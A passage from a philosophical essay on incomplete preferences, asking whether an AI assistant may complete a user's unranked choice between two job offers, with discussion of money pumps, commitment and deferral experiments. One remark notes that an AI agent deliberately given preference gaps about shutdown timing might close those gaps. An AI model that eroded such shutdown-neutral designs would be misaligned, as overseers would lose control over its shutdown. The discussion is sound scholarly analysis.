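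A defender of Railton can accept much of this by giving up the assumption that the informed adviser ranks everything. The adviser would still tell Lonnie to leave the milk alone, but she might tell Ana that either A or B would do. The account would then still correct mistakes but no longer guarantee a completion. Sobel and Rosati also don't prove that reflection never closes a gap. If Ana's range ended between 0.46 and 0.5 whatever order she considered the lives in, that would be good evidence that she was disposed from the start to come to prefer A.

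### Extrapolation that ends in more than one place

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, has terms for cases where reflection doesn't settle on one answer. He proposes that an AI act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wished to be, and had done their growing up together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A because he asked for it wouldn't help him. Three measures describe how things can get harder than this:

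- *Spread*: the extrapolation is unpredictable, intractable or random. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle*: the person's wishes conflict with each other. If Fred got the banana he wouldn't want it, and if he didn't get it he would complain.
- *Distance*: how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

Suppose 70% of the ways in which Ana might plausibly reflect end with her taking A, and 30% end with her taking B. This divergence is spread, and if she would regret whichever post she took, there is muddle too. An assistant that acted on the most likely outcome would accept A, but Yudkowsky recommends more caution. Where the course of humankind isn't predictable, he says the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". In its early stages, when spread and muddle are high, it should leave the problem pending and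 call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky also treats positive and negative instructions differently. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will love cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today. For Ana, a 70% chance of A would be a much stronger reason to keep that offer open than to accept it. However, Yudkowsky was writing about humankind as a whole, which can usually postpone a decision for longer than an employer will hold an offer open.

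Suppose every extrapolated Ana, by every route, reports that she can't rank the posts. This stable gap involves neither spread nor muddle, because the result is predictable and consistent. Its distance is also short, because today's Ana would agree with it at once. An AI that followed the extrapolation would reproduce the gap. Extrapolating someone's values therefore completes them only if reflection happens to do so.

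Spread also covers cases that call for different responses. For Yudkowsky, an outcome can be unpredictable because it is random, because it depends on facts the AI hasn't learned, or because it is too hard to compute. If Ana's answer depends on facts about her that the assistant could learn, more evidence will help. But her answer could also depend on a definite fact that shouldn't decide it, such as which friend she happened to talk to first.

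Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises this problem for theories that say something is valuable for a person because her idealized self would value it. There are many procedures for idealizing someone. They differ in what she reads and in what order, whom she talks to, and how far she may alter her own mind, and they can lead her to different values. She could ask her idealized self which procedure to use, but each procedure produces a different idealized self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that a person can't forever aim to approximate the self she would become in ideal conditions, and that she has to create herself, often in the here and now.

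Yudkowsky is less troubled by a related problem. Different starting definitions of what people want might lead to several stable endpoints, each best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever", as long as the result is a good place to live. That attitude makes sense when every endpoint is good, and Ana might say the same about her two jobs. But it doesn't justify letting an assistant choose the order in which Ana meets the arguments, because that could amount to choosing her job.

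He also doubts that there is a grand unifying theory of what to care about for people to discover. They will have to "find the answer the hard way, by making the decision", and he wants the AI to extrapolate this process of deciding. But his three measures don't address whether a decision somebody would make can replace one she has made.

### Values that include a refusal to trade

Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some gaps in how we rank values are part of the values themselves. In his view, a person who is willing to compare a friendship with a sum of money isn't fully capable of friendship. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability because refusing to compare is part of what makes the relationship a friendship.

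Ana might feel this way about her mother. She would consider a well-paid job that kept them apart for a month, but she would be insulted if a stranger offered her the same money just to stay away that long. A weighted total can't capture her reaction. If money has a fixed positive weight in the total, some amount of it makes up for a month of missed visits, so the assistant has put a price on them. Raising the price doesn't help, because she objects to the offer itself, whatever its size.

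Chang uses an unpleasant example to explain why people deny that some things share a common unit. If people measured children and beach holidays on one scale, losing dear Suzy might be as bad as losing twenty holidays, and losing troublesome Johnny only as bad as losing ten. But she thinks that things without a common unit can still be comparable. In earlier work, she argued against Raz that people who refuse to sell a friendship don't usually regard the money as a reasonable alternative they happened to turn down. They think that taking it would be wrong, which suggests that they rank friendship far above money.

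This objection seems right for many of the cases that make Raz's view attractive. Ana rejects the stranger's offer without hesitating, whereas she would hesitate if she had a gap in her preferences. Even so, a weighted total misdescribes her, because it puts a price on something she refuses to trade.

If Raz is right, reflection couldn't close this kind of gap without a loss. If Ana worked out what her mother's company was worth in euros, she would give up part of the relationship, and today's Ana would have good reason not to see that change as an improvement. But the argument doesn't apply to A and B. Ana already weighs work against family, if only roughly, and neither she nor her mother thinks that moving for a research post would be selling anything. The gap in her preferences between the posts needs another explanation, and so does any ranking she eventually reaches.

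### Commitment

Chang argues that when two options are on a par, a person can give herself a reason to choose one. She distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts outside the will, such as the quality of the laboratory or the length of the flight home, from *will-based* reasons, which exist because the person has committed herself to something. If the given reasons don't settle a choice, will-based reasons may do so.

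In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang develops the idea through love. You have no special reason to give Harry a kidney if he is just the barista who makes your coffee, but you do if you have committed yourself to him. Chang argues that committing to Harry means willing his interests to be reasons for you. This differs from making a promise, which needs someone to receive it, because you can commit to Harry, or to learning the piano, without telling anyone. It also differs from believing that Harry is wonderful, since other people could believe that without being committed to him. Chang compares willing something to be a reason with stipulating a meaning. A philosopher who wants one word for "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" can decide that "glig" will mean that, and from then on it does in her usage.

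Chang thinks that if a commitment is an act of will, it can't merely trigger a reason that was already there to be triggered, as a punch on the nose triggers a reason to make amends. Someone who wills a thing to be a reason presupposes that her willing can make it one. The triggering view would therefore need a principle that gives people a reason on condition that they try to create it, even though they can't. Chang finds such a principle incoherent, and adds that no clear-eyed rational person could make a commitment if it were true.

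Chang answers the worry that people could give themselves reasons to do anything by arguing that given reasons constrain the will. Nobody can will herself a sufficient reason to maim someone, because the given reasons already settle the question against it. A sceptic might still say that Ana has only formed a strong intention and has no new reason. This dispute matters less for completing a ranking, because if Ana now judges, all things considered, that she should take A, her preferences have changed, whatever the source of her reasons.

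Suppose she commits to her research, and that this raises the lowest weight on work she accepts from 0.4 to 0.5. (Chang doesn't describe commitment in terms of weights, but they can illustrate its effect.) A now beats B by 5.0 to 4.5 at one end of her range and by 5.6 to 4.2 at the other, so this gap has closed, but others remain. If B's family score rose to 7.5, for example, B would beat A by 5.25 to 5.0 at a weight of 0.5 and lose by 5.6 to 4.8 at 0.6. Her commitment fills only the gaps it bears on, not every gap as a completion would. An assistant that then stored one exact weight would still be adding something of its own.

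Ana could also take A without committing to it. Chang calls this drifting. Someone from a family of lawyers may go to law school because it is the easiest path or the one her parents would like, without committing to any feature of the law. Drifting is a rational response to a hard choice, since it goes against none of the given reasons. But because Ana may have drifted, an assistant can't infer a commitment from the job she took.

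It can make the opposite mistake too, because people can commit themselves without noticing. A woman who has lived with Harry for some years may find that more and more of her plans involve him and that she would give him a kidney if he needed one. On Chang's account, she may have committed to him before she became aware of it. Ana might likewise have spent the last year turning down everything that would keep her from her research. An assistant that pointed this out could be telling her about a commitment she had already made. It would need to be careful, since habit and fear can lead to much the same choices. Its information might also go out of date, because people can withdraw a commitment as freely as they make one, although doing so can have serious consequences if others have come to rely on it.

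### Whether a prediction is enough

In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang applies her view to machines that make choices for people. She thinks such machines will multiply whatever anyone decides, so designers should make them recognize hard choices. According to *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the machine should then present these choices to the people concerned, and forcing a ranking on options that are on a par is "a kind of value distortion". She doesn't think the machine can make the commitment for them. Wang also argues, for different reasons, that current AI agents lack the autonomy to resolve hard choices.

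Chang also holds that the relation between the options never permits a coin toss in a hard choice, although it does permit one if they are incomparable or if it is indeterminate which to choose. This is a little hard to reconcile with her view that drifting is rational. If Ana may drift into A because it is easier, it isn't obvious why she may not toss a coin because she is tired. The answer must be that tiredness is a reason to toss the coin that doesn't depend on how the posts compare. Chang allows outside reasons of this kind, such as saving time, and an assistant facing a deadline might have one too.

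The harder case is an assistant that knows Ana well. Suppose it has read ten years of her messages and predicts, with 90% confidence, that she would commit to A if left to decide. Does the prediction give the assistant a reason to accept A for her?

On Chang's account, a prediction that Ana would commit doesn't give her the reason, because only an actual commitment creates it. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers*, says that using a power of this kind necessarily involves an act of will, and Ana hasn't performed one. The answer doesn't depend on Chang's theory of where reasons come from. Even if a friend can predict that Ana would promise to lend him her car, she doesn't owe it to him until she promises. Similarly, a registrar can't marry a couple on the grounds that they would probably say yes.

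The prediction also doesn't show that A is the better post. If the two are on a par, Ana could commit to either without making a mistake, so her likely choice isn't evidence that the other is worse. Her likely choice would be evidence if the assistant doubted that there was a gap, since her leaning might come from a hidden weight above 4/9. The assistant would then be finding a ranking that already existed, as it would if she had already made a commitment without noticing. The difficulty arises only when the assistant predicts a commitment she hasn't made.

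The prediction may also depend on what the assistant does, because people often commit to the life they have. Ana might have a 90% chance of committing to A if the assistant accepts A, and an 85% chance of committing to B if it accepts B. Whichever post it accepted would then look like the right choice a year later. Even asking her which post she prefers could create a preference she didn't have before. A prediction that she would commit to A is therefore useful only if it specifies the conditions, and her commitment under conditions the assistant created is poor evidence of what she would have done on her own.

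A defender of extrapolation might reply that a sufficiently detailed model of Ana would really make a commitment, not just predict one. But that commitment would belong to the modelled Ana rather than to Ana herself. In another run, with the arguments in a different order, the modelled Ana might commit to B, and the assistant would have two commitments and no reason to prefer either.

The case for relying on a prediction is strongest when Ana can't choose. Suppose she is unconscious after an accident and both job offers expire on Friday. If the assistant does nothing, she will have no job, which she ranks below both posts. Sen read the story of Buridan's ass in a similar way. The ass starves because it can't rank two haystacks, although either would be better than starving. Doctors and relatives face decisions like this, and in many legal systems they are supposed to ask what the patient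 would have chosen. If a prediction is the best available evidence of that, ignoring it seems less respectful than following it.

Much of the justification for the medical practice comes from what the patient has actually done. A Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood all her adult life is still committed to refusing it when she is unconscious, because a commitment doesn't lapse whenever a person stops thinking about it, so her doctors would be following a decision she made. Dementia complicates this. Yudkowsky notes that extrapolating only from the present mind of someone with Alzheimer's disease might not produce a wish for what other people would call rescue. A relative would probably look to what the patient cared about before she fell ill, and so to commitments she really made.

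Ana has made no such commitment about the two posts, so the prediction has less authority in her case. But it still gives the assistant a reason to accept A on Friday. Both posts are acceptable to her, the assistant has to choose one now, and A gives her a better chance of waking up to a job she can commit to. The assistant can act on this without claiming that A is better for her or that she has already chosen it. When she wakes up, it should tell her what it did and why, and its model of her should still leave A and B unranked. If she then commits to A, the ranking is hers from then on. If she would rather write to the employer near her mother, the assistant's earlier prediction is no reason to talk her out of it.

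## Whether unranked options expose a person to avoidable loss

An assistant that leaves A and B unranked on Ana's behalf needs some assurance that she won't be worse off as a result. A fixed weight would protect her from the kind of waste Yudkowsky describes, but other safeguards might too. The standard test is to look for a money pump, a series of trades that her preferences allow at every step but that leaves her with something worse than an option she could have kept.

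### A pump that permits a loss

Ruth Chang described a pump for unranked options in 1997. In Ana's version, she has the offer of A, and a recruiter tells her in advance that she may swap A for B and then B for A−. A− is A with its work score reduced to 7.5, because the recruiter's fee comes out of her laboratory's budget. She leaves A and B unranked, so her preferences allow the first swap. A− scores lower than B at a weight of 0.4 on work (4.2 against 4.8) but higher at 0.6 (5.3 against 4.2), so A− and B are also unranked and her preferences allow the second swap. If she makes both, she ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by declining the first swap.

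Ben can't lose in this way. His single weight of 4/9 makes him indifferent between A and B, so he might swap A for B. He would then keep B rather than trade it for A−, because B scores 4.67 and A− scores 4.44.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) distinguishes money pumps that permit a loss from those that force one. Circular preferences lead to the forcing kind. In the opening example, a professor prefers an assistant professorship to a full one because it pays more, an associate professorship to an assistant one because it has more prestige, and a full professorship to an associate one, also for prestige. She pays the dean $20 each time she swaps to a post she prefers, and after three swaps she is back in her original post and $60 poorer. If she foresees the whole sequence, she will stop partway, but Gustafsson constructs another version in which she pays at the outset because she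 foresees what would follow.

Ana's preferences permit her to take a loss in this pump but don't require it. Gustafsson doesn't rest his case on pumps of this kind, because he finds them implausible as schemes for exploiting anyone. Ana may well stop at B, and the recruiter will then have exchanged one post for another and earned nothing. One might still think that permitting the loss is damaging enough, since rational preferences shouldn't even allow someone to throw something away.

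He does think it would be irrational for her to make both swaps knowingly, and he asks which of them is the mistake. His answer relies on four principles:

- *Single sourings*: it is irrational to end up with a worsened version of something that one knew one could keep.
- *Decomposition*: if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
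- *Separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still within reach.
- *Future-choice independence*: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person will in fact choose later.

When Ana swaps B for A−, she can no longer get A and doesn't prefer B to A−, so by separability that swap can't be the mistake. The mistake must be swapping A for B, and by future-choice independence it is a mistake even if she would have stopped at B. Gustafsson concludes that, as a precaution, a rational person doesn't give up a post for a later choice between a worsened version of it and something she doesn't prefer to it. If Ana follows this rule, she keeps A.

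### A pump that compels one

Gustafsson then uses this precaution to build a pump that compels Ana to lose. It requires worsened versions of both posts.

| Post | Work | Family | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| A− | 7.5 | 2 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| A−− | 7 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| B− | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Ana prefers A to A− and A− to A−−, and she prefers B to B−. She leaves every version of A unranked against every version of B. She has the offer of A, and the recruiter announces four stages:

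1. She may take A− and end the matter.
2. If she declines, she may take A−−.
3. If she declines again, she may take B.
4. If she declines once more, she chooses between B− and keeping A.

She can keep A by declining every offer, but Gustafsson argues that she won't. At stage 4 she might choose B−, because she doesn't rank it below A. Declining B at stage 3 could therefore leave her with B− and can't get her anything she prefers to B, so she accepts B as a precaution. This makes stage 2 a choice between A−− and B, and she might take A−− because she doesn't rank them. Declining A− at stage 1 could therefore leave her with A−− and can't get her anything she prefers to A−, so she accepts A−, although she could have kept A.

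For Gustafsson, it doesn't matter that Ana is unlikely to meet such a recruiter. He holds that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. Much of his book depends on this argument for completeness, since his cases for continuity and for the stronger forms of independence use completeness as a premise. He adds that completeness wouldn't require Ana to have ranked every pair of options in advance, only to be disposed to rank any two once she compared them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

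### Keeping track of what she turned down

The four-stage pump works only if Ana might take B− at stage 4, just after declining B. She can rule this out with a policy of never taking an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. Stage 4 then leaves her with A, so at stage 3 she can take B or go on to A. At stage 2 she won't take A−−, because she has already declined A−. Declining at stage 1 therefore leads to A or B. She prefers A to A− and doesn't rank B below A−, so the same caution that led her to pay now leads her to decline. The policy also protects her from the two-swap pump, because if she has given up A for B, she refuses A−.

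The policy never makes Ana act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades will come up, and she can predict her later choices and take them into account. Suppose she turns down X and goes on to a choice between Y and Z. She foresaw this choice, so she would have turned down X only if she didn't prefer it to both Y and Z. For the policy to make her act against a preference, it would have to rule out Y because she prefers X to Y, leaving her with Z although she prefers Y to Z. But by transitivity she would then prefer X to Z as well, so she wouldn't have turned down X. The same reasoning works for longer lists of options.

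The condition about knowing the trades is essential. Suppose Ana gives up A for B, and the employer near her mother unexpectedly withdraws, leaving her with a choice between A− and the dreadful post. She ranks both below A, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both, yet she should take A−. She has ended up with less than she could have had because of bad luck, not her preferences. Gustafsson also requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole arrangement in advance, since losing to someone who knows more needn't be a sign of irrationality.

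He calls this kind of policy the Conservative Approach, under which people should follow a plan they have adopted unless they prefer to deviate from it. He says that this would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. Ana's only reason for not planning to end up with B− was that she could have B instead. By stage 4, B is gone, so that reason no longer applies, and she doesn't prefer A to B−. If she refuses B− because she once could have had B, she is basing her choice on a sunk cost.

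Gustafsson may well be right that Ana would make no mistake by taking B− at that point. But the policy can protect her without being a requirement of rationality, as long as she adopts it and can predict that she will follow it. His precaution rule doesn't allow for this, because it applies even to someone who is certain how she will choose later. Suppose Ana is certain that she will refuse A−. If she swaps A for B, she ends up with B, which she doesn't rank below A. Gustafsson's rule still makes the swap irrational, since she could go on to take A−. That verdict is harder to accept than the idea that an earlier choice may settle a later one when a person's preferences don't.

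An assistant can follow the policy by keeping a log. In the earlier example of two wasteful trades, a log would have shown that the second trade left Ana with her original work score but a lower family score, so the assistant would have refused it.

### Choosing between whole plans

Ana can also lose by refusing a trade. Suppose the recruiter will exchange A for B, and then B for A+, the sweetened A. If she trades only for options she prefers to what she has, she refuses B and keeps A, although she could have had A+. To avoid this, she has to consider which trades will be available later as well as which options she has already turned down.

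Under the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good on every utility function in her set and better on at least one. She may choose any of the remaining sequences. If Ana knows she can later trade B for A+, she therefore gives up A for B, and may then either take A+ or keep B.

The Caprice Rule applies the familiar idea of an undominated option to sequences of trades. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that someone with gaps sometimes needs a stricter test. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges:

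| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher doesn't distinguish between overlapping ranges. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their ranges overlap in both. If she has one prize, the usual rule lets her give it to Carol, because she ranks nobody above Carol. She can't give it to Bob, because she ranks Ann above him, even though she ranks Bob and Carol equally.

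Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, excludes Carol too. It permits an option only if the person prefers nothing in the set to that option, or to any other option connected to it by a chain of indifference. The rule works whether or not preferences are transitive, so it applies to the teacher's judgments even if, as someone who believes in gaps might object, the teacher should have left Bob and Carol unranked instead of calling them equal. Bradley proves that, for finite sets, the rule always permits at least one option exactly when no circle of "at least as good as" judgments contains a strict preference. Ana's preferences are transitive, so for her it permits the same options as the usual rule.

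Dynamic Strong Maximality extends the test to plans. At each stage, Ana keeps the available plans that pass Strong Maximality. If some of these would also have passed at an earlier stage, she drops those that would have failed then. Suppose she has swapped A for B, and both stopping at B and going on to A− now pass. At the start, when she could still keep A, stopping at B would also have passed but going on to A− would have failed, so she stops at B.

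Agents who follow this rule are provably safe from money pumps. Their preferences never force them into a sure loss, and they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain that they could foresee. This holds for an agent who makes a new plan at every stage, one who predicts her later choices and works backwards, and one who sticks to an initial plan. It also holds when chance affects the outcome, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same. If she makes a new plan at every stage, the probability of an event must also not depend on what she plans to do after it. Gaps in Ana's preferences therefore needn't expose her to avoidable loss if she can plan ahead.

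### Whether past choices close the gaps

These rules might protect Ana by gradually making her behave as though she had a complete ranking. This is called trammelling, meaning that repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent may still choose. If it went far enough, her preferences would still have gaps, but the gaps would no longer affect what she did.

If Ana knows all her options from the start, she can pick any undominated plan, and the later stages need not narrow that choice. Once she is on the plane to A, an observer can predict that she will take A, but her preferences also permitted the plan that led to B. Bradley makes a related distinction between the choices a person's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and those she actually makes. This argument concerns how to describe Ana's behaviour, though, and a critic may care more about what she does after boarding than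 about what she could have done at the start.

Unexpected offers can produce real trammelling. Suppose Ana chooses B over A and thinks the matter is closed, but a year later the recruiter returns with A−. Her preferences alone would let her keep B or take A−. If she applies Dynamic Strong Maximality to her whole history, however, she has to keep B, because she could have had A earlier. But extra stages that bring no new options don't narrow her choice. And she always remains free to choose among options that she leaves unranked against one another, as long as she prefers no possible option to any of them.

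A stronger guarantee applies to agents who can sort their options into classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes. However many choices such an agent makes, at least one option from each class stays open. But Ana can't sort her options this way. She ranks the dreadful post below both A and B, so all three would have to be in the same class, but she can't rank A against B. She has only the weaker guarantee, which covers posts that no possible offer could improve on, and few real offers are like that.

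### Completing a ranking by precommitment

Another argument for completeness is that a capable agent with gaps in its preferences could do better, by its own standards, if it committed in advance to filling them. This argument doesn't depend on Ana's preferences being irrational.

Two friends share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree. The first likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, and the second likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. The first friend would refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy, and the second would refuse to trade anchovy for pepperoni. They therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

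Before any offers arrive, the pepperoni lover and the anchovy lover could sign a contract. With some probability, the pepperoni lover gives up the right to block the move from mushroom to anchovy. With some other probability, the anchovy lover gives up the right to block the move from anchovy to pepperoni. They can choose these probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

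The contract is possible because the pair's preferences are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that the pair prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. Ana's response to sweetening showed the same pattern. Without this pattern, the options fall into tiers, and a utility function can represent the preferences by giving each tier a number. According to this argument, a capable agent will keep committing itself in this way until no strong incompleteness remains, and will then behave as if it maximized a utility function.

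Ana's weights of 0.4 and 0.6 can replace the two friends in the example. Suppose her assistant is equally likely to start with A or B. If it starts with A, someone will offer B in exchange, and if it starts with B, someone will offer A+. An assistant that makes only trades Ana prefers will refuse either offer, so it is equally likely to end up with A or B. If it instead commits to a weight of 0.43, which ranks A+ above B and B above A, it will accept either offer and is equally likely to end up with B or A+. The chance of B is unchanged, but A+ replaces A. By Stochastic Dominance, Ana should prefer the assistant that commits to the weight.

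This is a real gain, but the assistant can get it without completing her ranking. If it knows which offers might come up, it can compare plans:

| Plan | Expected score at weight 0.4 | Expected score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Accept both trades | 4.7 | 5.05 |
| Accept only A+ for B | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| Accept only B for A | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The Caprice Rule excludes the plan of refusing both trades, because accepting both is better at every weight. It permits the other three plans. The assistant can carry out any of these without recording a particular weight as Ana's, so the argument shows that deciding on trades one at a time is wasteful, but it doesn't show that having incomplete preferences is wasteful.

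### Offers that nobody can foresee

A defender of precommitment can reply that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. The Caprice Rule can handle some of this uncertainty. Suppose Ana has A and can swap it for B, and she thinks there is an even chance that she will then be offered A+. If she would accept that offer, swapping gives her an even chance of A+ or B, with an expected score of 4.7 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.05 at 0.6. Keeping A scores 4.4 and 5.6 at the same weights. Each prospect scores higher at one of the weights, so she can't rank them and may keep A.

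The critic will object that if Ana keeps A and the offer would have come, she has missed A+. If the offer wouldn't have come, she has A instead of B and prefers neither. So swapping never leaves her with something she ranks lower and sometimes leaves her with something she ranks higher. But this comparison treats unranked outcomes as though they cancelled out, and the same method produced circular preferences among three lotteries in the discussion of opaque sweetening. It also ignores how much Ana would give up by swapping at a weight of 0.6.

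Precommitment doesn't reliably help an assistant that can't look ahead, either. Suppose it has to accept A or B, and two situations are equally likely. In the first, accepting B would make A+, an improved A, available. In the second, accepting A would make B+, an improved B, available. The assistant misses an improvement if it chooses A in the first situation or B in the second. If it chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of missing one is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is.

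If the situation that leads to A+ has a probability of 0.6, a commitment to B reduces the chance of missing an improvement to 0.4. To reduce that chance further, the designer would have to make the assistant look ahead, and the assistant could then follow the Caprice Rule. The commitment also means that the assistant never chooses A, although none of Ana's preferences supports excluding it.

Still, defenders of gaps must concede that an agent may have no reason to keep them. Agents usually have a reason to protect their existing preferences. If someone reversed Ana's preference for A over A−, she would later choose A−, which she now ranks below A. But if she came to prefer A to B, she would later choose A, which she doesn't now rank below B. A single weight strictly inside her range would never lead her to a choice that her present preferences forbid. This is a serious difficulty for researchers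 who want to give AI agents gaps on purpose, for example between an early and a late shutdown, so that the agents won't spend resources on influencing the timing. Such an agent might have no objection to closing the gaps its designers relied on.

### Choices that depend on the past

The protective policies can also look arbitrary, because they can treat people with the same preferences and remaining options differently based only on their histories. Suppose Ana and a colleague, Clara, have the same weights and face the same choice between B and A−. Ana has just given up A, which Clara never had. Ana has to refuse A−, but Clara may take it.

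This seems a minor drawback, because Ana's history decides only a choice that her preferences leave open. It would be more serious if the policy applied for life. A woman who turned down a brilliant research post at 25 might have to refuse every lesser one at 50 if she couldn't rank it against what she already had. But the case for the policy concerns trades that she could foresee and plan together, so she can drop it when an unconnected offer arrives. She may then end up with something worse than she once turned down, but so may someone with complete preferences who gets an unexpected offer. An assistant that makes thousands of small trades should treat them as parts of one plan, because further trades are predictable even if each particular one isn't.

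The Caprice Rule doesn't complete Ana's ranking bit by bit, contrary to a related complaint. Each choice she makes restricts the next, but a record of what she has turned down isn't a record of what she judges better. She could swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then refuse to swap A for B+. If these choices revealed a complete ranking, the two swaps would mean that A and B were equal, so B+ would have to be better than A. The Caprice Rule allows all three choices, because she ends up with A and prefers none of the other posts to it. Someone who saw only where she ended up could explain it with a complete ranking, but that is possible after almost any single choice and doesn't show that the ranking is hers.

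### From a capable agent to Ana

Even if the argument for precommitment succeeds and every capable agent would fill its gaps, it doesn't follow that an assistant serving Ana's idealized values should fill hers. The best completion for trading depends on which offers are likely. The weight of 0.43 was useful because people with A could get B and people with B could get A+. If people with B could instead get A, and people with A could get B+, the assistant would need a weight such as 0.46, which ranks B+ above A and A above B. At 0.43 it would refuse to give up B for A. Only the job market differs between the two cases, so neither weight can be a discovery about how much Ana cares about her mother. When the argument calls for random commitments, the completion also depends on a lottery.

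The benefits of precommitment also come entirely from strict preferences that the agent already has. The two friends gain because both already prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they can sign the contract without changing their minds about anchovy. Similarly, Ana could authorize her assistant to trade at a weight of 0.43 for the next year. The assistant would then be following her instructions, and it could still record A and B as unranked. The argument does not support the assistant adopting the weight without asking her and treating it as her considered view.

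There is a better case for completing the assistant's own working preferences. In the version of the argument about an agent that can't look ahead, a designer with more foresight makes the commitment for it. A developer may have that role for a simple assistant, and may have good reason to give it a fixed weight for trades it can't plan as a group. But this doesn't give the developer or the assistant the same role towards Ana.

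The concession about gaps doesn't justify the step either. If the assistant fills a gap with a weight from Ana's range, she won't end up with a post she ranks below one she could have had. But she can still object that the assistant settled a question she wanted to decide herself. Her objection doesn't depend on her preferences between the posts, because she could make it even if she were content with the one she got.

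## What people do when they are allowed not to rank

Ana's objection to an assistant that fills her gap applies only if people have such gaps. Economists and psychologists have looked for them by letting people decline to rank two options. The results are hard to interpret, because Ana might decline for other reasons. She might like the two posts equally, lack a fact about one of them, want to avoid the effort of thinking, or prefer flipping a coin to being responsible for the choice. Sweetening can rule out indifference, but not the other explanations.

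### Paying to postpone, or to toss a coin

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount of money, at a small cost. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), participants could commit at once to either the lottery with slightly larger prizes or a slightly larger sure amount, or they could keep the choice between the original versions open. A week later, the experimenters picked one decision at random and either paid out the commitment or asked the participant to make the postponed choice.

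In Ana's case, the equivalent would be each employer improving its offer if she signed today. She could take the sweetened A, take B with shorter hours, or wait a week and choose between the original offers. Ben is indifferent between A and B, so he prefers either improved offer to both originals and should sign today. Someone who waits is therefore not indifferent. The experiment is a sweetening test with real money, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude from it that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

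The design is less able to rule out that Ana pays to wait because she expects to know her preferences better next week. A person who has complete preferences today, but thinks they may change, has the same reason to wait. Postponing is good evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show whether the pair would still be unranked after a week of thought.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, offered a random choice instead of a delay. Participants chose between a lottery with known odds and a gamble with the same two prizes but unknown odds, or let a randomizing device choose for them. Over a series of lotteries with different odds, about half of them used the device more than once. An indifferent person could use it once, at the odds that made the two options equally good. At any better odds she should take the lottery, so the series also works as a sweetening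 test.

But some people may prefer using the device to choosing either option, because mixing the two can feel like a hedge to someone who dislikes unknown odds. Cettolin and Riedl therefore ran a second experiment in which using the device could cost a small amount. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, of the people who used it repeatedly, half always refused to pay and about a third always paid. Those who always paid seem to like randomizing, while those who refused behaved as people with gaps in their preferences would, using the device only to get past a choice they couldn't make.

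Those gaps differ somewhat from Ana's, because the model that fits the refusers gives them a range of probabilities, while Ana has a range of weights. Nobody knew the odds of the second gamble, so the refusers' hesitation might disappear if someone told them the odds.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, use a stricter standard. They count a choice as evidence of a gap in preferences only if broad classes of complete preferences could not produce it. They find that people deliberately randomize because of indifference, hedging and gaps. Choices that violate expected utility theory often can't be explained by more flexible theories of complete preferences either. A critic can usually invent some complete ranking to explain a single odd choice, but many such rankings fail to explain the choices observed here.

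### Forced and optional choices

If forcing people to choose makes them invent answers, their answers should conflict more often than those of people who can put off choosing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this in a St Andrews laboratory with five headsets that cost about the same but had different features. Participants saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick from each menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it, and one participant in four won the chosen headset. In the first of two experiments, winners lost £4 if they changed their earlier choice from that menu and £1 if they had put off choosing. In the second, these amounts were £6 and 50p.

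About 35% of the people who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of the menus. Of those who could defer, 71% made choices that never contradicted one another, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. (A contradiction would be picking the wireless headset over the basic one from one menu, and the basic one from another menu that also included the wireless one.)

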